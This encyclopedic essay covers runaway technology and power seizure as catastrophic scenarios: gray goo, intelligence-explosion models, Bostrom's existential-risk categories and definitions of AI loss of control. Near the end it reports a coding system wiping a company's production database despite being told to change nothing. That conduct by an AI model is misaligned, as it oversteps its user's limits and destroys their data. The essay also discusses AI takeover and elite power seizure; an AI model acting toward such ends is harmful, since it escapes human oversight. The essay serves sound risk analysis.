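# Runaway technology and seizure of power by a small group as catastrophic scenarios

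## The two dangers and where the pairing comes from

For decades, writers on advanced technology have feared two catastrophes, runaway technology and the seizure of power by a small group. In a runaway, a technology copies or improves itself until people can no longer stop, correct or contain it. The classic example is a robot the size of a bacterium that builds copies of itself out of soil and living matter. If such robots got loose and multiplied faster than anyone could destroy them, they could consume the biosphere, whatever their makers had intended.

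In a seizure of power, a few people use technology that works as they intend to take control of a state, or of the world, bypassing the existing checks on power. Suppose a president and a handful of allies command machines that can do the work of soldiers, police and civil servants. They could ignore a lost election, because carrying out their orders would no longer depend on people whose refusal might have stopped them.

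Runaway technology would leave no human in charge, while a seizure of power would leave a few people in charge and everyone else without a say. A perfect method for controlling machines would prevent a runaway but leave a seizure just as possible, since whoever held the controls could still use them against everyone else.

### Machines that displace people, and states that can do without them

The American engineer K. Eric Drexler put the two dangers side by side in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He wrote it to introduce molecular nanotechnology, the proposed construction of materials and machines atom by atom. The book's central device is the assembler, a molecular machine that could build a very wide range of things, including more assemblers. Most of the book is hopeful, but Chapter 11 covers what could go wrong and treats the two dangers in separate sections, "The Threat from the Machines"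 and "Engines of Power".

In "The Threat from the Machines," Drexler describes how machines could displace living things, including people, through competition, even if nobody wanted that to happen. Early transistor computers beat the best vacuum-tube computers because they had better parts. Early artificial replicators might likewise beat the best organisms because their parts would be better than those of living cells. Artificial plants could crowd out real ones, and hardy artificial bacteria could spread like pollen and consume whatever they landed on. AI systems that outdid people at thinking could displace them too.

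"Engines of Power" considers the same machines in the hands of a state. Drexler argues that governments have needed their populations because power has depended on human labour. A state with replicating assemblers and capable AI could build its weapons and run its economy without workers. It could then watch and manage its people far more closely than any earlier police force did, or get rid of them.

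Both sections assume that machines will come to do what people now do, without people's help. People would then lose a competition with the machines if nobody controls them, or lose the bargaining power that came from being needed if a state does. Showing that this assumption is false, or won't come true for centuries, would weaken both fears.

The fear of replicators predates Drexler. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a technical survey of the field, lists discussions of the subject from every decade since the 1950s and credits Drexler's book with the first proposals for safeguards. The survey also corrects him on the accident that made the book famous, "gray goo", the nickname for replicators that consume the biosphere. It says that molecular manufacturing carries no risk of producing gray goo by accident. A device would have to meet five requirements at once to behave that way, and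 the remaining worry is that somebody might deliberately build one that does.

"No risk at all" is a strong claim for any engineering field. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, argues more cautiously that precautions could make an accident extremely unlikely. Engineers could avoid self-replication altogether, make the robots depend on a chemical that does not occur in the wild, keep them in sealed environments, or design them so that almost any mutation would disable them. He concludes that malice is a bigger worry than accident, but he doubts that engineers will always be free to take these precautions. He compares the case with nuclear technology. A country could in principle use it only for reactors, which cannot destroy the planet, but in practice it also led to an arms race and to arsenals on hair-trigger alert. In 2004, Drexler said he wished he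 had never used the phrase "gray goo".

Deliberate release of replicators remains a credible nanotechnology scenario, though accidental release has lost much of its credibility. Deliberate release fits awkwardly into the pairing of runaway technology and seizure of power, because a terrorist who releases replicators to kill everyone starts a runaway on purpose without seizing power.

### Who decides, the machines or an elite

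The pairing reached a much wider public in April 2000, when *Wired* magazine published Bill Joy's essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". Joy, a programmer who had developed the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system, was then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Near the beginning of the essay, he reproduces a long passage about the future of intelligent machines that he had found in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), a book by the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil was quoting Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, whose mail bombs killed three people and wounded many others between 1978 and 1995. One of the bombs had gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Joy condemns the crimes without reservation, but he saw some merit in the reasoning of this one passage.

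The text comes from the manifesto, signed "FC", that The Washington Post (1995) printed in September of that year. It starts from the supposition that computer scientists succeed in building machines that do everything better than humans can. Machines would then do all the work, and people would either keep control over the machines or let them make all their own decisions.

Kaczynski describes people slowly losing control to machines by becoming dependent on them. In his account, people let machines make more and more decisions because the machines' decisions are better. Society meanwhile grows more complicated, until nobody is able to make the decisions that keep it running and switching the machines off would amount to suicide. He says explicitly that he expects neither a voluntary handover of power nor a deliberate seizure by the machines. His scenario is much closer to what later writers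 call gradual disempowerment than to a sudden escape.

If people do keep control, Kaczynski continues, ordinary individuals may still run their own cars and personal computers, while a tiny elite runs the large systems. He thinks this is already the case, but that in the future better techniques would give the elite more control over the masses, and the end of human work would make the masses superfluous. A ruthless elite might exterminate everyone else. A humane one might use propaganda or biological methods to lower the birth rate until the rest of humanity died out. A kind-hearted one might look after people's physical needs, give them hobbies, and treat anyone who became dissatisfied, so that people lived on, perhaps happily, with "the status of domestic animals".

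This closely resembles Drexler's argument. In both texts, rulers become dangerous because they no longer need the people they rule, and the machines that remove this need are the same ones that might otherwise escape control. The second branch of the fork is the weak point, because Kaczynski asserts without argument that a tiny elite will control large systems. He gives no reason why courts, elections or rival institutions could not keep that control divided among many people, which would be a third possibility. The manifesto is also less tidy than the extract Joy printed. Kaczynski goes on to consider the case in which AI fails and human work remains necessary, allows for mixtures of the different futures, and concedes that his list is incomplete.

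Someone can also accept the fork without sharing Kaczynski's politics. He wanted to destroy industrial society, and he accepted the risk that the attempt would put dictators in charge of it because he saw little difference between a democratic industrial system and a dictatorial one. That difference is central for anyone who fears a seizure of power.

Joy mostly feared runaway technology. The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000) complained that sensationalists, or perhaps Sun's business rivals, had seized on the Kaczynski extract, when Joy's main concern was destructive self-replication. Joy argued that only large governments had been able to build nuclear weapons, because the weapons were complex and costly and the materials hard to get, and that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics would lack these barriers. He therefore worried about small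 groups or individuals causing destruction, such as a lone scientist who makes a lethal virus. The idea of a small ruling group entered his essay chiefly through the Kaczynski quotation.

A response to Joy in *The Invisible Future* acknowledges that he is no Luddite and groups him with Einstein and Oppenheimer, physicists who had worried publicly about the bomb. Joy insisted that the threat had changed in kind since their day. John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, who wrote on technology and society, objected that he had tunnel vision because he followed the technologies forward but left out how societies respond to them. The objection has some force against Joy and more against the passage he quoted, in which the public does nothing between the arrival of the machines and its own disappearance.

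### What makes a catastrophe existential

Bostrom's paper supplied a common measure for endings as different as gray goo, drift into dependence on machines, and a population of well-kept human pets. He sorts risks by scope and intensity. Scope is whether a risk affects one person, a local group, or all of humankind and its successors. Intensity is either endurable or terminal. Victims can recover from an endurable harm or find ways to cope with it. A terminal harm kills them or cripples them irreversibly, so that they can no longer live the kind of life they aspire to. Existential risks are global in scope and terminal in intensity, meaning that a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". An existential catastrophe is that outcome itself, whether an event or a process.

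Bostrom's scheme uses subjective probability, based on the best knowledge people have when they must decide. His example is the first test of an atomic bomb, which some of the scientists involved had worried might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk because nobody could be sure at the time. On this view, a scenario may deserve attention before anyone has shown that it is possible.

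He then divides existential disasters into four categories, whose names play on T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending with a whimper. The division relies on his idea of posthumanity, meaning a society of people, or their successors, whose abilities and lifespans technology has greatly increased.

- A *bang* is extinction in a relatively sudden disaster, whether accidental or deliberate.
- A *crunch* leaves human life going on in some form but permanently prevents it from reaching posthumanity.
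- A *shriek* is a posthumanity that realises only a very narrow part of what would have been possible and desirable.
- A *whimper* is a posthuman civilisation that develops, gradually and irrevocably, until the things people value have almost or entirely disappeared.

The scenarios discussed so far fall into these categories as follows, two of them into more than one.

| Scenario | Category | What decides it |
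|---|---|---|
| Gray goo | Bang | Replicators destroy intelligent life |
| Flawed superintelligence | Bang or shriek | Whether the machine wipes out humankind, or takes over and carries out faulty goals |
| Repressive global regime | Crunch or shriek | Whether the regime blocks posthumanity, or permits only a small part of its possible good |
| Slow evolutionary erosion | Whimper | Competition favours beings that spend nothing on what people value |

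The superintelligence in the second row is a machine whose intellect far exceeds any human's. Bostrom's example of a flawed one is a machine that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device to do so, killing the person who asked. In the last row, beings that devote no resources to play, art or affection outcompete those that do over many generations, without malice or accident. Bostrom thinks only coordination through a singleton, his term for a single decision-making agency at the top of the world order, could prevent this.

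Bostrom already includes the seizure of power by a small group in this scheme, where he classes it as a "shriek". He supposes that a few people control the first superintelligence and can select its goals. If it appears suddenly and is powerful enough to take over the world, the future may reflect only the peculiar values of its owners or designers. The loss in this scenario occurs because the superintelligence serves only those few people's intentions, even though it works as they intended.

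Another of his shrieks combines both dangers in one person. An upload is a human mind transferred from a brain to a computer. Such a mind might find ways to make itself smarter, and the smarter version might be even better at improving itself, until it was far smarter than everyone else and could stop others from uploading. Runaway technology and the seizure of power are easy to tell apart in their pure forms, but here a runaway process leads to the rule of one individual.

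In 2002, Bostrom ranked the bangs roughly by how likely he thought they were, to give later discussion a starting point. He put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, badly programmed superintelligence fourth and accidental gray goo sixth. He thought crunches were much less likely than bangs, but gave shrieks a substantial probability. He also thought it would be misguided to put the overall probability of existential disaster below 25%. He called this his subjective opinion, and did not derive it from a model or data.

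### Extinction and lasting dystopia

Of the four categories, only bangs require everyone to die. The others allow people, or their descendants, to survive in a world that has gone permanently wrong. Bostrom also includes survivable harms among his smaller-scale examples of terminal harm. He lists life imprisonment alongside death for a single person, and permanent enslavement alongside genocide for a group. A dystopia, as used here, is the same kind of harm on a world scale, a lasting state in which people survive but live under conditions they would reject and cannot change.

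Whether such a state is existential depends on how long it lasts. Bostrom classes a Nazi-style Reich that lasts a decade as a global but endurable harm, because humanity could eventually recover. He adds that "endurable" does not mean acceptable, and that the regime could be terminal for many individuals and for the groups it persecuted. The same regime with no prospect of ending would be an existential disaster, even if it were no crueler in any given year.

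If an elite exterminated the masses, as in Kaczynski's scenario, almost everyone would die, but humanity's long-run potential might recover if the survivors rebuilt a large and flourishing civilisation. Bostrom's definition would then not count the killing of billions as existential. This is a reason not to use the definition to rank evils, but not a reason to discard it, since it measures damage to humanity's whole future.

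Existential catastrophe and dystopia also do not always coincide. Bostrom cites Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, in which a stable world government permanently stops humanity's development, as a familiar picture of a crunch. Huxley's citizens are mostly content, as Kaczynski's human pets might be. Whether such a world is a dystopia depends on whether its people must reject it as they are, or whether it is enough that they would have rejected it if their rulers had not shaped them. Whether it is an existential catastrophe depends on how much one values the future that the regime has closed off. Bostrom values that future so highly that he counts even a peaceful failure to reach posthumanity as a crunch. A reader who thinks that a decent, static human society would be good enough will accept his verdict on extinction and permanent tyranny but reject it on peaceful failure.

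Extinction and dystopia also differ in what it takes to make them permanent. Extinction needs no further action to last, while a tyranny must survive rebellions, quarrels among its rulers, and the succession from one generation of rulers to the next. Bostrom therefore specifies that his repressive world government must have means, such as advanced surveillance or mind control, to secure itself against insurrection. Without such means, even a regime that ruled the whole world would be temporary, like the decade-long Reich, though nobody living under it in its tenth year could be certain that it would end.

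## When a technology amplifies itself

A self-amplifying technology adds to its own capacity to produce more, either by copying itself or by improving itself. Bacteria copy themselves when a cell divides into two, and both of those cells can divide again. AI would amplify itself by improvement if AI systems did the research that makes AI systems better. Self-improvement may produce machines that are better than the original at finding the next improvement, whereas copying only produces more of the same machine.

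In both cases growth can start too small to notice and later become too fast to stop. How far it gets depends on quantities people can estimate, such as the heat a replicator gives off or the extra effort each new discovery takes.

### Thirty-six doublings in ten hours

The standard illustration of copying comes from Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, in a passage that *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reproduces. Drexler imagines a single assembler of a billion atoms floating in a bottle of chemicals. It places a million atoms a second, so it copies itself in 1,000 seconds, about as long as a bacterium takes to reproduce in good conditions.

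Every copy also starts building, so the number of assemblers doubles every 1,000 seconds. After ten hours, or 36 doublings, there would be 2^36 of them, about 69 billion. The original assembler working alone would have made only 36 copies. If built of carbon, the 69 billion machines would together weigh little more than a milligram, so they would still be easy to miss. Another 28 hours of doubling, however, would bring them to the mass of the Earth.

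Drexler knew the copies would never get that far, because the bottle would run dry first. The doubling continues only while every copy can find what it needs, so the danger depends on how long copies could keep finding it outside the bottle.

### The limits to gray goo

Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, tried to answer this with numbers. "Ecophagy", the eating of the environment, is his more exact name for gray goo. He assumed a smaller and faster replicator than Drexler's, one that has 70 million atoms and copies itself every 100 seconds. If nothing slowed it down, one such replicator could turn all the carbon in living things, about 1.1 trillion tonnes, into copies of itself in about 7,600 seconds, a little over two hours.

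Shortages of energy and raw materials would slow the replicators down. Ordinary rock contains roughly a thousand times less carbon than living matter, and its natural radioactivity supplies only a few trillionths of the power such machines need. Living matter offers both carbon and energy, so the replicators threaten the biosphere rather than the rock beneath it. Even in the biosphere, some elements run short. Existing designs for diamond-like machines contain up to 8% sulphur, while the human body contains about 0.2%. Waiting for enough sulphur could make each copy take up to 41 times as long to build.

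Biomass alone may also supply too little energy to turn all of its carbon into diamond replicators, because diamond holds more chemical energy than the biomass it would be made from. This shortage would not save the biosphere, since the unused carbon could still escape into the air as carbon dioxide.

Distance would slow an accidental release more than an attack. Replicators released at a single site and drifting on the wind at 10 metres a second would need about a month to cover the world. An attacker who released them at a million evenly spaced sites would cut this to 40 minutes.

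Waste heat sets a much tighter limit. Freitas assumes that building a kilogram of replicators gives off about 100 megajoules, five times the energy in a kilogram of wood. The Earth can lose this heat only by radiating it into space, and it radiates more only when it gets hotter. Replicators that worked too fast would boil the water in living things, and at still higher temperatures they would burn the biomass they feed on.

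Suppose the replicators work just fast enough to hold the Earth's surface at 27 °C. Their exponential growth then ends when they weigh 0.001% as much as all living things. From that point, their building rate is limited by the fixed amount of heat the planet can lose per second. Each doubling takes twice as long as the one before because it involves twice as much building. The last 17 doublings take about seven months in total.

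To keep the warming to about 4 °C, which Freitas took as roughly the level that climate monitoring would detect at once, the replicators would need about 20 months. He also considered replicators that feed on carbon in the sea and on the seabed, which hold far more of it than living things do. He calculated that their heat would reveal them before they had used a billionth of that carbon.

These reassuring figures depend heavily on the assumed 100 megajoules. Drexler estimated that nearly reversible chemical processes could in theory give off a thousand times less heat, and the final doubling could then take about 1,000 seconds without boiling the water. Freitas replies that nobody has a design anywhere near that efficient. Living cells, after billions of years of evolution, still use about 38 megajoules per kilogram of carbon they fix.

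Heat would also provide only a warning, and someone would still have to destroy the replicators. Freitas thinks defenders with comparable nanotechnology could do it if they had prepared. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Bill Joy thought such a defence so dangerous that he could not imagine anyone deploying it.

### Manufacturing without free-living replicators

Freitas asked how fast free-living replicators could spread. In their 2004 paper "Safe Exponential Manufacturing," published in the journal *Nanotechnology*, nanotechnology researcher Chris Phoenix and Drexler asked why anybody would build them. Foresight Institute's *Drexler Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004) includes the abstract. Drexler's early proposals had borrowed from biology, where a cell carries everything it needs to reproduce. His later designs resemble a factory small enough to fit on a desktop,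 in which tiny machines make small parts and other machines join these into larger ones. A machine removed from this production line would be inert.

Such a "nanofactory" could still increase production, since its products could include parts for more nanofactories. But the machines inside it would not need to move about, live off natural resources or mutate. Phoenix and Drexler argue that governments can and should prohibit anything resembling a dangerous self-replicating nanomachine. They worry more about other weapons, which would be easier to build and more likely to attract funding.

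Drexler co-founded the Foresight Institute, which wanted to turn public attention away from gray goo, so its press release is not a neutral source. The argument itself also establishes only that gray goo is unnecessary. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* lists the five capabilities that a device would have to combine in one small package:

- mobility, to travel through the environment
- a shell that keeps out ultraviolet light and unwanted chemicals
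- control, meaning a full set of blueprints and the computers to interpret them
- a metabolism that breaks down random chemicals into simple feedstock
- fabrication, to turn the feedstock into new machines

The laws of physics do not appear to forbid the combination. The survey finds essentially no military or commercial use for it, but mentions that it could be used for blackmail or built by the sort of hobbyist who releases computer viruses.

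Nobody has yet built a nanofactory, let alone a replicator that could draw its energy and materials from wild plants, so even gray goo made on purpose remains a distant prospect.

### A chain reaction under control

People already run an amplifying process safely in several hundred nuclear reactors. When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases two or three neutrons, each of which may split another nucleus. Engineers describe the reaction by k, the average number of new fissions each fission causes. The reaction dies away if k is below 1, grows if it is above 1, and runs at constant power if it is exactly 1. Operators adjust k with control rods, which absorb neutrons.

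Control rods would move too slowly to control the reaction if fission released every neutron at once. In a typical water-cooled reactor, one generation of fissions follows another within about a ten-thousandth of a second, so with k at 1.001, power would rise more than twenty-thousandfold in a second. But about 0.65% of the neutrons from uranium-235 emerge seconds later, when fragments of the split nuclei decay. As long as k exceeds 1 by less than this fraction, the reaction cannot grow without these late neutrons. With k at 1.001, power then takes most of a minute to double, which gives operators and automatic systems time to act.

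In most nuclear reactors, the reaction weakens as they heat up, so a rise in power tends to limit itself. In the Soviet reactor at Chernobyl, however, boiling in the cooling water strengthened the reaction at low power, which helped cause the explosion of 1986.

A reactor amplifies without running away because its designers made sure, before switching it on, that k would stay close to 1 and change slowly. Nobody has reliably measured the corresponding number for self-improving AI.

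### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

In 1965, I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, published "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

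I. J. Good's idea was mostly about how an intelligence explosion would begin, as IEET's *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* points out in defending it. Someone who accepts that an ultraintelligent machine can exist will find it hard to deny that it could design a somewhat better one. Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow is doubtful. If each new machine is twice as good at design as the last, but its successor is ten times as hard to design, every generation takes longer than the one before.

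Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues make this objection to Good in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). They distinguish automating AI research from a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress keeps speeding up without any growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. Good's argument supports the possibility of automation, but acceleration requires a further premise about how fast research gets harder. A simple model makes this premise precise.

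### How returns to research set the pace

Suppose AI systems do all AI research, and their capability is the amount of research they can do in a month. Let r be the number of times capability doubles when cumulative research doubles. Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months.

If r is 1, capability doubles whenever the total amount of research doubles. The second doubling then needs twice as much new research as the first, but the AI systems doing it are twice as capable, so they finish in another 12 months. Every later doubling also takes 12 months, so capability grows at a steady exponential rate.

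If r is 0.5, total research has to quadruple for each doubling of capability. Each doubling needs four times as much research as the last, but the systems doing it are only twice as capable, so it takes twice as long. If r is 2, total research has to grow only by a factor of 1.41, so systems that are twice as capable complete each doubling in about 0.71 times as long as the last. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

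| r | Research needed, relative to the previous doubling | Successive doubling times in months | Time for ten doublings, about a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 12, 24, 48 | About 1,000 years |
| 1 | 2 times | 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 2 | 1.41 times | 12, 8.5, 6 | About 40 months |

If r is 0.5, AI still improves itself, but each doubling takes twice as long as the last. Freitas's replicators slow down in the same way once waste heat limits them.

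With r at 2, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into about 41 months. At that point the formula diverges, meaning that it gives infinite capability. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for this infinite case. Other writers use it for any rapid growth in AI capability caused by AI systems improving AI systems.

### Why no real process diverges

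At r = 2, the formula predicts that by the twentieth doubling, capability takes about half a day to double. No laboratory could design, train and test a new model in that time. The formula relies on three assumptions that don't hold for long: an improvement starts to speed up research as soon as somebody finds it, research needs nothing except intelligence, and r never changes.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) works out the effect of the delay. Burtsev's "reproduction number" compares how strongly an improvement in AI raises later research productivity with how fast research gets harder. If it exceeds 1, small gains grow from one development cycle to the next, as fissions multiply when k exceeds 1. Adding researchers or computing power can speed up this growth, but a gain can multiply by no more than the reproduction number in each cycle. With a reproduction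 number of 2 and the six-month delay that Burtsev assumes, a gain could at most double every six months.

The development cycle thus slows AI progress much as delayed neutrons slow the chain reaction in a reactor, but nobody designed the cycle as a safeguard, and laboratories want to shorten it.

Computing power is likely to limit progress early, because researchers need it for experiments as well as for training finished models. About 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final training runs and the rest into experiments, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The world's stock of AI chips doubles about every seven months. In the example with r = 2, the third doubling of capability takes six months, so from then on the AI researchers' capability would grow faster than the supply of chips for their experiments.

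Whether this would stop them depends on how well ingenuity can replace experiments. A better researcher may choose more informative experiments or learn more from small ones. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure this in 2025 from changes in the relative prices of labour and computing power, but their results were inconclusive.

Partial automation also limits the gains. If two steps in building a model each account for half of the computing cost, and AI improves only one of them, the total cost can at most halve, even if that step becomes free. Some improvements have low limits as well. A program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates until it reaches a part of the work that AI does not help with.

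Research also tends to get harder. Steady progress in fields from agriculture to semiconductors has required ever more research effort, and the limited data on software and AI algorithms show a similar pattern. Some algorithms help only when developers train larger models, so a laboratory with a fixed supply of chips might discover methods it could not yet use well.

More AI could eventually loosen the limit on chips. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill describe loops in which AI designs better software, designs better chips, and helps produce more chips. The software loop could run fastest because it needs no new factories, but without them it also reaches the limit on computing power first. Better chip designs and more chip plants would raise that limit, but more slowly, because they depend on construction and manufacturing.

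### Objections and replies

The philosopher David Thorstad argues at length against the intelligence explosion in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). Its defenders claim that machine intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate for long enough to leave humans far behind. Thorstad considers this an extraordinary claim and thinks they have not provided the strong evidence it needs. He argues that good ideas get harder to find, that a single slow step can hold back a whole research process, and that hardware will run into physical limits. He adds that huge increases in computing power have often produced only modest improvements in what computers can do.

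The growing difficulty of ideas does not refute the model, because r already includes it. The outcome depends on whether ideas get harder faster than AI researchers get better. Other industries offer only partial guidance, because better AI supplies more capable researchers, while higher crop yields do not make crop scientists cleverer. This argument shows only that r could exceed 1, and anyone who predicts an explosion still has to give reasons for thinking that it does.

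The point about modest improvements is harder to assess because it depends on how useful each improvement is, which test scores alone can't settle. A gain of a few points on a test for each large increase in computing power may look disappointing, but it could still sustain an acceleration if it makes the model much better at research.

AI could also advance a long way before it reaches any limits to growth. In Burtsev's simulations, research always becomes hard enough eventually to bring the reproduction number back below 1. He sets one threshold for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad competence across economically or scientifically important tasks, and a higher one for superintelligence. Without feedback, his simulated AI takes 24 years to reach AGI and another 72 to reach superintelligence. With the strongest feedback he tries, it takes four and a half years to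 reach AGI and less than half a year more to reach superintelligence. Even feedback too weak to amplify itself brings superintelligence forward by about 22 years. Burtsev chose these settings to illustrate the mechanism, not to forecast, but the results show that an explosion isn't necessarily harmless just because it must end.

Another objection is that the acceleration, even if it happens, may not reach the wider world. AI might get very good at tasks that can be checked quickly and automatically, such as making code run faster, and so speed up the research that depends on them, while improving much less at work that is hard to score. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. They also note that a narrow system might happen to find a general advance, such as a way of learning from far fewer examples, which would spread the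 progress to other fields.

Politics could also slow AI progress. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Such opposition will matter less if AI researchers find ways to make progress without more computing power.

### Evidence on AI that improves AI

Reports on this subject often use the term "recursive self-improvement", which has no settled meaning. According to a note for METR (2026), an organisation that measures the capabilities of AI systems, some people apply it to any use of AI in AI research, and others only to fully autonomous or faster-than-exponential growth. AI already contributes to AI research, but it is uncertain how strong the feedback loop is.

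Researchers have tried to estimate r by comparing past growth in research effort with past growth in the efficiency of algorithms. Ho and Whitfill (2025) did this for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Their estimates fall on both sides of 1, with wide margins of error. They warn that the available measures of research effort and its results are very imperfect.

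In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), written for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson and Houlden use a range for r from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. This range is wide enough to allow either a slowdown or an explosion. In the simple model, each doubling would take nearly three times as long as the last if r were 0.4, about 11% less time if it were 1.2, and about 40% less time if it were 3.6.

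The value of r also doesn't settle what is happening now, because it describes a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the present loop by multiplying three quantities. The first is the return to research, which corresponds to r. The second is the rise in research productivity for each point a model gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many AI benchmarks. The third is the number of points models gain from more efficient algorithms. Acceleration sustains itself if the product exceeds 1.

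They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They use 6.5 for the gain from better algorithms, so the product exceeds 1 only if each additional point makes research at least 15% more productive.

One estimate of the actual figure compares two Anthropic models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025 and the more recent Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies from around February 2025 found no clear gain in engineers' productivity from using AI. In a later survey, Anthropic staff estimated their own gain at fourfold. Over 16 points, that is about 9% a point, compounded, which is below the 15% threshold. Reaching the threshold would have required a gain of more than ninefold.

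The loop passes the test only if two high estimates are both right. The first is an estimate by Ho, also listed in the paper, that algorithms improve tenfold a year once all stages of development count. Putting tenfold into the same formula lowers the threshold to about 7%, which is low enough for the loop to pass with the fourfold gain. The second is the fourfold gain itself, which the paper describes as very likely an overestimate. A METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and even a twofold gain would come to only about 4% a point.

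The same paper also approaches the question through spending. In its model, the effect of better AI on research depends on the share of the research budget spent on running AI systems as researchers, and on how much a more capable model is worth compared with more copies of the old one. At the paper's highest estimate of that value, the share would have to reach about half of the budget to meet the 15% threshold, or about a quarter to meet the 7% one. Cunningham and colleagues have almost no data on what laboratories spend, but they think the share is still low compared with spending on staff and experiments.

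It is rising fast, however. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by internal coding systems had grown a hundredfold in six months. An OpenAI chart discussed by the programmer Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's spending on coding agents rising from near zero in February 2026 to about $600 a day by late August. These figures measure the resources used for research, not its results. A company would be unlikely to keep spending more if it saw no benefit, but it might also be doing so in the hope of future benefits.

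Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the best-known figures. According to the summary in *RSI Is the New AGI*, Claude wrote about 80% of the company's code in 2026, up from less than 5% before the preview release of its coding tool. Engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. Anthropic also compared its models' research decisions with those of its researchers. The models' decisions were better in 50% of cases for Claude models from 2025, and in 64% for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

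The comparison of decisions is the most relevant to research, because many people expected AI to have difficulty choosing what to try. Lines of code are a poor measure of progress, since eight times as much code need not contain eight times as many useful ideas. Research also requires computing time, so an engineer who writes code instantly may still have to wait to test it. All of these figures come from a company that sells the models, and outsiders cannot check them.

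A METR test on a public problem gives some independent evidence. Programmers have competed to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and 82 successive improvements have made training 33 times faster. METR estimated that a further 1% gain takes about 16 hours of human work, or $2,500. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026. The models made only small contributions, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become*.

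This fits a pattern that *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares to picking low-hanging fruit. An AI agent quickly makes the easy improvements and then stops, so a large early gain is weak evidence of how long the gains will last. In the METR test, people had already made most of the easy improvements before the agents began. METR published the results in July 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and newer models may find harder improvements.

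*Economics* concludes that the loop is probably too weak at present to sustain an acceleration, but that it is getting stronger. In their note for METR, the two authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. None of the bottlenecks they examined has overwhelming evidence behind it.

Forecasts often concern different events, so they need careful reading too. In a METR study of August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20%, and forecasters with strong track records a chance of 8%, that growth in effective computing power would become three times as fast by 2029. Effective computing power counts better algorithms as well as more chips, so this is a forecast of acceleration. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without human help. This is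 a forecast of automation, which could come true even if r is below 1. Each successor would then take longer to build than the last.

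## When a technology escapes human control

People control a technology when they can foresee roughly what it will do, stop it, and correct the results. They can lose one of these abilities and keep the others. For example, people can switch off a strong chess program even though they can't predict its every move.

Something that grows quickly can still be under human control if it depends on people to survive. Yeast in a brewery tank can double in number every few hours, but the brewer controls the tank it lives in. The brewer knows when fermentation will end, can halt it early by chilling the tank, and can pour away a bad batch. Cane toads spread much more slowly, but they can live without anyone's help. In 1935, Australian scientists released about 2,400 of them in Queensland to eat the beetles that were damaging sugar cane. The toads have since crossed much of northern Australia, advancing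 at most a few tens of kilometres a year, and nobody has found a way to stop them.

### How hard it must be to regain control

Official definitions of losing control of AI differ on how hard it must be to regain control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The European Union's Code of Practice for developers of general-purpose AI sets a lower threshold, defining the risk as people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

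Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, show how much the two approaches differ by discussing a coding system that wiped a company's production database after its user had told it to change nothing. The case arguably meets the European definition, because the user had failed to direct the system reliably, but it falls outside the International AI Safety Report's definition, because control was easy to regain.

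Stix and colleagues used the report's 2025 wording, "no clear path to regaining control", which left unclear whether a very expensive recovery would count as a loss of control. The 2026 wording includes such cases. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its emergency advice on the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible".

Because "loss of control" covers such different events, Stix and colleagues propose three degrees. A "deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. A "bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is hard but possible to contain. A "strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. They place the line between a deviation and a bounded loss at about $1.4 billion of economic damage, a threshold they adapted from a US national risk assessment.

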